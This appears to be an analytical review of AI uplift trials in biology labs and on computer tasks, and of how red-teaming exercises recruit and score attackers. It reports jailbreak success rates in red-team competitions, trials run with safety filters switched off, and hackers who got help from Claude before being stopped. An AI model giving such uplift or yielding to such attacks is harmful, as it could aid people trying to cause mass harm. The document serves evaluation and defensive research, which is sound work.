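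## What uplift trials measure in recruited novices

Testing whether AI helps with laboratory work requires a laboratory, safety training and participants who can spare weeks, so uplift trials are small, and their results are easy to misread. The leading models of mid-2025 gave novices no significant benefit in a laboratory but a very large benefit on biology problems at a computer.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

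Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues asked their 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to attend 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

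The five tasks model the steps in making a virus, but the organisers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that nobody could build anything dangerous. They gave goals but no instructions, so participants had to work out which materials to request and how to use the equipment. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

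The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so. The last column of the table gives the success rates the researchers assumed when they decided how many people to recruit.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) | Assumed beforehand (internet, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
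| Measuring out liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | – |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 53%, 58% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 58.5%, 85.5% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 42%, 63% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | – |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 18.8%, 40.4% |

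The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant (80% against 63%). That comparison is less reliable because people already knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep attending.

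The AI group's lead in virus production partly reflects the order of the tasks. Only people who had succeeded in growing cells could attempt to produce the virus, and 53 people in the AI group and 42 in the other group had done so. Of those, 26% in the AI group and 21% in the other group produced the virus, a smaller gap than the one in the table.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a lead at the start of a task tends to reappear at every later step.

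The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, knowing that few people had completed the harder tasks, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still the best single summary of the trial because it uses everyone's results, not just those of nine people.

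Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### How low success rates cost the trial its power

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Detecting a gap that wide takes about 150 people.

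Only nine people in the whole trial succeeded, so at least eight of them would have had to come from the AI group for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need about 630 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

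The planners' assumptions were nearly right for growing cells without AI but far too optimistic for the other two core tasks. They expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, but the AI group did slightly worse at this than the internet group.

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result before it was known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, came closest with 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though with so few virologists the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

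If the median forecast had been right, the trial would have had roughly a three in four chance of finding a significant difference. So the null result is some evidence against that forecast, and the size of the estimated effect is stronger evidence.

### What the null result rules out

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with effects large enough to matter. In this trial, the 95% interval for the difference in completing the core tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. The upper end would mean that AI doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%, and the lower end would mean that it seriously hindered participants.

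But the interval excludes the 15-point gain that the median forecaster expected and the 21.6-point gain that the planners assumed. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not enable most novices, or even a quarter of them, to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, though the models may still have made a smaller difference.

Reporting a result in percentage points or as a ratio also affects how large it seems. If the success rate among novices rose from 5% to 10%, the increase would be only 5 points and 90% would still fail, but twice as many would succeed. Which description matters more depends on how many people try and what happens when one of them succeeds, and a trial can't measure either.

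### Control participants who use AI

A trial can also miss an effect because people in the control group use AI anyway. Suppose that AI raises success from 10% to 30%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it and benefits fully. The control group's success rate is then 15%, and the trial finds a gain of 15 points instead of 20. In general, if a share c of the control group gets the full benefit,

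measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference.

In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI for help with the study, in at most a quarter of the sessions. If the admissions are complete, the rate of AI use in this group, c, is at most 5.3%, so a true effect of 10 points would appear as about 9.5. Excluding these four people didn't change any of the conclusions.

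Participants may not admit to breaking a rule, but the organisers blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, so most cheating would have had to happen at home, where participants weren't supposed to study at all. It is hard to believe that enough of them cheated to shrink the 21.6-point effect the planners assumed to 6.9 points, the largest the data allow. That would have required about two-thirds of the control group to use AI secretly and with full benefit.

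People in the AI group who don't use AI also shrink the measured difference. If they make up a share d of their group, the measured difference is (1 − c − d) times the true one, provided that AI would have helped them as much as anyone else. Two of the 77 people in the AI group left within 48 hours without opening a model. Together with the four people in the control group who admitted using AI, they would reduce a 10-point effect to about 9.2 points.

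This dilution matters more in trials with less supervision. Zhang and colleagues tracked all AI use on their own platform but say they can't rule out that people in the control condition used AI elsewhere. If they did, the true effect was even larger than the large effect the study found.

### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people, mainly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked on the written problems over two months, alternating between problems with AI and problems without it. Another 47 people with a science background and some programming experience mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours, depending on the problem.

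The computer study's headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Active Site's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so comparing it directly with 4.16 exaggerates the difference between the two studies. From a 5% baseline, the computer study's interval corresponds to success rates about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high. This overlaps slightly with Active Site's range of 0.74 to 2.62, but the gap between the two estimates is still too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

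On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. The exception was a molecular biology test, where the experts scored 33% and the novices with AI scored 25%.

Novices with AI also outscored novices without it on seven of the eight sets. The eighth was a long coding task about designing a virus, where people scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference there because they gave everyone the paper the task was based on. If so, much of AI's value on the other sets may have come from finding the right information. But this result is hard to interpret, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

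The results from the written part of the study are less reliable than the number of questions suggests, because the nearly 400 attempts came from ten people. Adding questions makes the estimate for those ten more precise, but does little to show how much the benefit varies between novices.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet. The task was a common procedure that takes about three days.

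On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If AI made no difference, a split at least as favourable to AI as the first attempt's would occur about a quarter of the time. Experts had also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers say, but they are about as consistent with no uplift.

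The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could talk and watch video, kept telling participants to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't do this, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a control group that mostly succeeds leaves little room for improvement. This works only if many people succeed with AI. In the Active Site trial, almost nobody in either group completed the core tasks, so the researchers had very little to compare. A task that 20% to 50% of the control group can finish is usually safer.

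### Why the studies disagree

| | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people near Boston, half of them in biological sciences | 10 employees of a national laboratory | 10 people mainly from outside the sciences; 47 with science and programming backgrounds |
| Tasks | Five laboratory tasks | One laboratory procedure | Eight sets of problems on a computer |
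| Time | Up to 156 hours | Two attempts of about three days | 1.5 to 13 hours per problem |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | ChatGPT with o1 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Training and help | Four hours of AI training, no help with the tasks | Help from an expert when stuck | Some had experience of testing models |
| Outcome | Completing three core tasks | Completing the procedure at the first attempt | Correct answers |
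| With AI | 5.2% | 60% | Just over 17% |
| Without AI | 6.6% | 20% | About 5% |

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Hong and colleagues. The choice of models can't explain the difference, since both studies offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Time and safety filters can't explain it either, because participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had far more hours and used models without filters. Differences in participants' training are a weak explanation, since everyone in the laboratory trial had some training and those who used AI more were not detectably more successful.

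Differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. Many of the laboratory novices were studying biology and knew roughly what to search for, so AI had less to add. A film graduate given a virology question knows much less about where to start. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with less biology experience benefited more, but they could check this only for growing cells.

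Pay may also have affected the results. Most people doing the written problems earned an hourly wage regardless of their score. The researchers point out that this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to struggle for an hour and a half with a question they didn't understand. People with AI could get a decent answer with much less effort. If the control group gave up easily, the study overstates how much AI would help someone determined to find the answer. The laboratory trial paid a bonus for completing it, and most people in both groups attended nearly every session.

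The main reason is probably the nature of the tasks. On a computer problem, participants can submit the model's answer as their own. Answers written with AI were longer and looked more like a model's writing, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they often contained text from a model. Participants would sometimes have scored higher if they had copied more. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. In a laboratory, a novice who gets a correct answer from a model still has to do the physical work.

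Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a lack of manual skill was only part of what stopped the laboratory novices. They went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, focusing on the choice of which pieces of DNA to use, a decision that people could make entirely on a computer.

According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces at once, including wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. So 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded at the hands-on work, rather than the 21% implied by the original count of 56.

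The models had often given wrong advice about these decisions. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, 25 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, because the 29 people who got the plan right were probably more careful or more able than the rest. It still shows how one bad recommendation early in the task can hide the benefit of good advice later.

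Researchers could test planning and manual work separately. Experienced technicians could carry out plans that novices had written with or without AI, which would measure how much AI helps with planning. A second group of novices could carry out a correct plan with or without AI, which would measure how much it helps with manual work. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly recommend splitting a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even people who failed the previous one.

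### Trials with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the Active Site trial. The newer models also cope better with badly written prompts. This makes greater uplift likely in a new trial, but in November 2026 the researchers still described such a trial as future work.

After the forecasters had learned the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues asked them to predict the outcome of a repeat with 2026 models. The forecasters expected little change, and their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They may have overcorrected after badly overestimating the first result. A repeat of the same size couldn't distinguish 7% from 5%, so it would detect an improvement only if the newer models helped a great deal.

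Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has reported more success. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes a finding from the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". That describes what people achieved with AI, whereas uplift is the difference from what they would have achieved without it. In Active Site's trial, 55% of the internet group grew cells without AI. Hong and colleagues place the institute's work among earlier laboratory studies that were very small, short, or both.

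AI developers have also run uplift trials, mostly on written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of them (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts and no evidence of uplift in a 2025 laboratory study with eight people. In its trials of the Claude 4 models, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's results on planning how to acquire a bioweapon contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The Active Site trial also included Opus 4, so the same model can appear to help a lot with planning but little with physical work.

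Anthropic later tested people with much more training. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the company's tests of the 2026 model, describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 on plans for a catastrophic biological attack, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was significant, although even the best plans had flaws.

The ratio in that trial is 1.7, lower than the 2.53 for the older Opus 4, but ratios from different trials can't rank models unless the control groups are equally good at the task. The biologists in this trial's control group already scored 0.37, so even perfect plans in the AI group would have given a ratio of only 2.7.

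*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes new biology tests that measure what OpenAI's model can do without human participants, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments or carrying out laboratory work in a simulation. These tests are quick enough to run before a release but are an uncertain guide to uplift. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone outscored novices using them on most problem sets, but on one set of especially hard questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

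Uplift trials have also spread to computer security. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) concerns a trial that the AI Security Institute commissioned to find out how AI affects the hacking ability of people below expert level. Hacking is in one respect easier to study than biology, because the real task takes place on a computer and a trial can come much closer to it without participants having to learn to handle cells. However, a practice network still lacks defenders whose jobs depend on detecting intruders.

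Stronger models have improved people's written plans, at least in developers' own trials, and probably give better laboratory advice than earlier ones. How much more novices can now accomplish in a laboratory is still unknown.

### Which novices the results describe

The Active Site result applies most directly to people like its participants, who were not typical of the public. The 127 who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. An increase of one standard deviation in reasoning ability was associated with nearly double the odds of success in growing cells.

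A group of average ability would therefore probably do worse with or without AI. If the odds of growing cells were half as high in both cases, the success rate would fall from 55% to about 38% without AI and from 69% to about 52% with it. The benefit of AI would still be about 14 points. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on people's scores, though the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. The estimated benefit may therefore apply to other novices better than the estimated success rates do.

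Even people similar to the participants would face different conditions outside the trial. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. Success in the trial is therefore easier than success at a complete project. But the trial was also harder in some ways, because participants could not study the tasks in the evenings, work together, or ask questions on an internet forum. A student who had help from a friend in a biology department might do much better than the internet group, and AI might then add less.

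Eight weeks may also be too short. A METR researcher who helped run the trial points out that it measured both what a model can do and how well people can use it, and many participants may have been slow to learn to use it well. Someone with a year would have more time to learn and to recover from bad advice.

In the trial, the models of mid-2025 probably helped capable beginners who worked alone for eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory a little with individual tasks, but did not raise the share who completed the core tasks by as much as 15 percentage points. Anyone applying this result to malicious actors has to explain how differences in skills, resources and persistence would change it.

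## Who takes part in red-teaming exercises

An uplift trial compares success rates, while a red-teaming exercise collects a kind of sample of a model's failures. Participants try what occurs to them and what the organisers reward, so even the same group would find different failures under different rules.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted nearly 15,000 chatbot conversations by subject. Some came from ordinary users who had flagged a reply as undesirable, and the rest came from three red-teaming exercises: one with crowd workers at Anthropic, one at the DEF CON hacker convention, and the researchers' own at Google DeepMind. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the crowd workers' conversations but about 1% in each of the other two exercises. Maths made up 9% of the DEF CON conversations and almost none in the other two exercises. A quarter of DeepMind's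 conversations were grouped under gender and race bias, which many of its instructions asked for.

Advice and recommendations were the subject of 30% of the conversations that users had flagged, but less than 1% of the red-teamers' conversations. Anyone who had used these exercises to predict users' complaints would therefore have missed the most common subject. The exercises differed in their participants, instructions and models, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered most. A reply that annoys a user also isn't necessarily dangerous.

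### Four ways to recruit attackers

Organisers can hire crowd workers, invite experts, open an event to the public or offer prize money. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's exercise with crowd workers. The *Challenge Report* (2026) covers an event for invited experts run by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. The figures for the public event at DEF CON come from the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a prize competition held by the company Gray Swan AI.

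| Source | Exercise | Who took part | Reward | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Anthropic, published 2022 | 324 Americans, 307 of them from Mechanical Turk | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations on Mechanical Turk | Up to half an hour per set, with repeats allowed |
| Invited experts | Singapore, January 2026 | Over 80 people from 14 countries, with backgrounds in AI, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology | Token prizes for top scorers | Three hours |
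| Public event | DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 people, including 220 students | Points | Two and a half days |
| Paid competition | Gray Swan, March and April 2025 | Almost 2,000 people worldwide | $171,800 in prizes | 30 days |

Each recruitment method leaves out different people. About half of the 115 crowd workers who answered Anthropic's survey were women, but none were under 25, and about two-thirds had a degree, twice the national share. The Singapore experts had to be fluent in English and known to a partner institute. The DEF CON exercise drew people who attended a hacker convention in Las Vegas and were willing to queue. The 2024 NIST pilot was much easier to join because any adult living in the United States could enrol online. A month-long competition favours people with spare time and a realistic chance of winning.

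The label "expert" covers people with very different backgrounds and levels of experience. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who red-team language models, including research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. Outsiders often can't tell who was missing from an exercise. Weidinger and colleagues found that very few reports give the demographics of the people who judged the results, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* notes that companies don't disclose all their methods.

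The rewards also influence what people look for. At DEF CON in 2023, participants earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group, according to the broadcaster KQED. The following year, the organisers asked for flaws that the model's published documentation didn't mention, as a winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Anthropic paid most of its crowd workers by the set, and some of them saved time by resubmitting the same sentence with a word or two changed. DeepMind paid by the hour so that workers had no reason to rush.

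An earlier Singapore exercise, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), gave participants three points for getting a biased reply with one prompt and one point for getting one with three prompts. Of the successes, 86% took a single prompt. This shows that bias can appear immediately, but it does not show how often that happens in ordinary use, because the scoring rewarded participants for finding such cases.

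### Prolific and skilled participants

About 50 of Anthropic's 324 crowd workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, counting both successful and failed attempts. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each worker's skill and found that some were much more effective than others.

The Singapore exercise of 2026 shows differences in skill more directly, because everyone had the same three hours and the same seven tasks, each given once in English and once in a regional language. Every participant solved at least one task in each version, but only six of the 80 or more solved all 14.

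Organisers sometimes deliberately select participants for skill. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that after the NIST pilot, Humane Intelligence chose the team for its next event from the 30 highest scorers. This is a sensible way to find more failures, but success rates from the two events would not be comparable even if both had tested the same models.

### What an average success rate means

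Suppose that 95 of 100 participants succeed on 1% of their attempts and the other five succeed on 40%. The overall success rate is about 3% if everyone makes the same number of attempts, but 20.5% if the five skilled people enjoy the work and make half of all the attempts. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases, and no participant succeeds at either rate.

An attacker may also need to succeed only once. If attempts succeed independently of one another, each of the 95 has an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, while each of the five is practically certain to succeed. To predict a real attacker's success, we would need to know which group, if either, the attacker resembles and how many attempts they would make.

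The success rate in the Gray Swan competition depends on whether attempts or sessions are counted. Participants succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%), but in 12.7% of sessions. Every model also failed repeatedly in every category of behaviour that participants targeted. The rate per attempt might be useful to a company that cares about typical use, but these repeated failures should matter more to one that could lose its customers' data through a single breach.

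Rates from different exercises are even harder to compare. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from often-stereotyped groups succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts (63%) in 45-minute sessions. At DEF CON in 2023, judges accepted 76% of the submissions that claimed to show faulty maths, according to ITPro Today. Participants chose which attempts to submit, so that figure mostly measures how often judges agreed with them. These rates don't show that the models in these exercises were about 20 times as vulnerable as those in the competition.

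Comparisons between models within one exercise are more reliable if the organisers assign people to models at random. Ganguli and colleagues did this, and their main comparisons held after they adjusted for the most prolific and most effective workers. The Gray Swan researchers added OpenAI's o3 late and warn that this may make it look weaker than it was, probably because participants had already practised for weeks.

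### Whose judgement counts as harm

People often disagree about whether an attack has worked. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate a sample of the attacks, agreement between the reviewers and the original attackers was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reducing the five-point ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49.

Some of this disagreement depends on people's backgrounds. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which race, gender and region influenced what people found objectionable. In their own exercise, 225 people attacked a model and 286 judged the results. For conversations about hate speech or stereotypes, they compared judges who belonged to the targeted group with judges who didn't. Members said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for non-members, but its tables give 38% or 39%,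 which fits better with the separate results for hate speech and stereotypes. Members saw a violation in 50% of hate speech cases and non-members in about 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also expected people to be better at getting the model to attack their own group, since they know the stereotypes. They found no clear difference between members, who got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, and non-members, who did so in 29%. There is therefore better evidence that background affects how people judge harm than that it affects how well they find it. However, the instructions specified which rule to break and which group to target, and background may matter more when people choose their own targets.

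The 2024 Singapore exercise gave participants more influence over its subject. Fifty-four experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people joined online. The experts first voted on which biases mattered most in their own countries. Gender was among the top three in China, India, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, but not in the other four countries. Only India chose caste, and only Vietnam chose age, because people there tend to be biased against the young.

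Some of the failures are hard for an outsider to recognise. One participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean would notice that these Chinese, Indian and Malay names match local stereotypes about each offence, but many foreign readers would not.

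Judges accepted 67.2% of the replies that participants flagged in regional languages such as Thai and Korean, and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it calls the results indicative and notes that participants' language skills played a part. However, staff linked to IMDA judged the English replies, while each country supplied its own judge for the regional language, so the gap could also arise because local judges are stricter or better at spotting local stereotypes. Giving both sets of replies to the same bilingual judges would help to separate these explanations.

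### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Suppose that 200 people take part in an exercise and find 40 kinds of failure, 15 of which only one person found. Those 15 give a rough indication of how much the group missed. If many failures were found only because a particular person took part, the group probably missed others that someone else would have found.

If the organisers had left out one participant at random, they would have missed an average of 15 / 200 = 0.075 kinds of failure. The next similar participant should therefore add about that many. At this rate, another 100 people would find seven or eight new kinds, or somewhat fewer, since new failures become scarcer as the search goes on.

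To estimate the total number still unseen, the organisers also need the number of kinds that exactly two people found. Suppose it is nine. If each rare failure turns up λ times on average in an exercise of this size, the numbers found by nobody, by one person and by two people should be in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number unseen is then

(found once)² / (2 × found twice) = 15² / (2 × 9) = 12.5.

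The estimate of 12 or 13 is a minimum, because some failures are surely rarer than others, which makes the true number higher. The 200 people have found at most about three-quarters of the failures that people like them could find.

A few people can strongly affect this estimate. If three especially skilled people made 12 of the 15 single discoveries, the exercise would have found only 28 kinds without them. The estimate also depends on what the organisers count as a separate kind. If they list bias against each nationality separately, they will have more single discoveries and a higher estimate.

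Both calculations apply only to people like the 200, working under the same rules. If all of them write in English, a failure that occurs only in Khmer can't appear, so it adds nothing to the 15, the nine or the estimate. This is the lack of overlap that weighting can't correct. If everyone thinks alike, few failures may be found only once, and the search will look almost complete.

Anthropic's red-teaming data had similar gaps. The models had been trained on computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that tried to misuse their ability to code. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally also found a type of successful attack that was absent from the crowd's data. Researchers could not have predicted either gap from any statistic calculated from the crowd's attacks.

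### When the participants needn't be representative

Defenders of red-teaming usually argue that it aims to find failures, not to represent a population. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes the main objective as covering as much as possible of the harm a system could do. One genuine example proves that a failure exists, whoever found it. For a developer who wants a list of failures to fix, 30 top scorers are more useful than 30 random members of the public.

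This defence works as long as the organisers claim only that the failures they found are real. It doesn't support a claim that a model is safe because the team found few failures, since that depends on which failures the team was able to find. Coverage also requires a varied team, even if not a representative one. IMDA officials told GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards which appear robust in English can fail in other languages. A team of English speakers, however skilled, would be unlikely to notice such failures.

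More participants also mean more work for the people who check their reports. *To Err is AI* (2024), an account of DEF CON's 2024 exercise from the model developer's side, lists this workload among the main difficulties. In the invented exercise, if another 100 people filed ten reports each, the organisers would have to read 1,000 more reports to find seven or eight new kinds of failure. They would probably learn more from 20 people who speak a language that nobody in the first group speaks.

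The defence is also weaker when developers use the number of findings to decide what to fix first. In the 2024 Singapore exercise, gender bias made up 26% of the accepted findings and socio-economic bias 19%, and IMDA suggests that such a breakdown could show developers where to strengthen their safeguards. But each category's share was almost the same among everything participants flagged before judging. Gender bias may have come first because the models handle it worse, or because participants tested for it more often. Organisers could distinguish between these explanations by recording every attempt in each category, including those not submitted.

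## Recruited participants and real threat actors

The choice of participants matters more in uplift trials than in red-teaming exercises, because governments and companies use uplift results to judge what a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state could do with AI. A red-teaming exercise can be useful even if its participants are nothing like criminals.

Researchers cannot draw a sample of real threat actors. Nobody keeps a list of would-be bioterrorists, and anyone planning an attack would have to hide the plan to get into a study. If a participant admitted to planning one, the organisers could not reasonably give that person a laboratory and an unrestricted chatbot. Prisons hold some people who have tried to cause mass harm, but a sample of prisoners would leave out those who were never caught.

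Researchers therefore recruit students, professionals and experts as stand-ins. Paskov and colleagues warn that these participants differ systematically from real adversaries in their motives, incentives and constraints, so the estimate depends on how well the pay and the task imitate the real situation. Some studies use role-play, which can give participants a hacker's goal but not a hacker's skill or risk of prison. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) told participants to play "the role of a hacker" and steal files of card PINs from a network of 40 systems. The instructions also explained what hackers are, so the researchers evidently didn't expect much experience.

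### How the two groups differ

A difference between participants and threat actors can affect both how often people succeed with AI and how much AI improves their chances, though not always in the same direction. For example, someone with a skilled accomplice is more likely to succeed but has less need of a chatbot.

The table applies this to the Active Site laboratory trial. "Too low" means that the trial probably understates the figure for threat actors.

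| | Trial participants | Threat actors | Success rate with AI | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hourly pay and a bonus | Profit, ideology or orders | A little too low | Unclear |
| Persistence | 156 hours over eight weeks | As long as they choose | Too low | Probably too low |
| Prior skill | Novices | From novices to weapons scientists | Too low for trained people | Unclear |
| Money | Free laboratory and materials | From almost none to a state budget | Too high for the poor, too low for the rich | Unclear |
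| Teamwork | Alone | Alone or in groups | Too low for groups | Probably too high for groups |
| Fear of detection | None | Arrest or worse | Probably too high | Unclear |
| Safeguards | Switched off | On, unless the actor gets round them | Too high | Too high |

Most of these entries rest on reasoning, because hardly anyone has measured the differences. Hong and colleagues provide some evidence on motive. Their participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, so a lack of commitment probably explains little of their failure. But with more time, the AI group might have turned some of its lead at the intermediate steps into completed tasks. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected that a complete beginner with AI would gain little at first but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

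Prior skill could increase or reduce AI's contribution, because experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers but also need less help. Anthropic's trial with PhD-level biologists found a clear benefit for written plans, but this doesn't show how much the biologists would gain in a laboratory. The METR researcher who helped run the Active Site trial wants pilot studies of expert uplift to start now, and expects them to be much harder than novice trials, partly because success at original research is difficult to define.

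Money matters because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and obtaining these could be the hardest part for a lone novice. A state programme already has buildings, staff and suppliers. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Weber, a former American defence official, as saying that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. A trial of novices working alone provides almost no evidence about what AI would add to a state programme.

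Participants also had to work alone, whereas the members of a group can share out the work and correct one another's mistakes.

Fear of detection probably makes success less likely, since someone afraid of the police may avoid suppliers, colleagues and anyone else who might ask questions. It could also make AI more useful, if a chatbot answers questions that the person wouldn't dare ask an expert. But commercial chatbots keep records, and it is unknown how much this deters people.

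Safeguards don't stop everyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes hackers who got extensive help from Claude models before the company stopped them. Other actors can download an open model and remove its safeguards, though the best open models are some months behind the leading ones. The trial therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, what most people could have got from the same models at the time.

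### From a success rate to expected harm

Even a perfect estimate of how often threat actors succeed would leave out how many of them try. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected harmful successes = number of would-be actors × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds.

An uplift trial measures AI's effect only on the last term, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that there are 1,000 would-be actors, that 1% of them try, and that 2% of attempts succeed. Suppose also that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, the Active Site estimate for a typical laboratory task, and triples the number of people who try.

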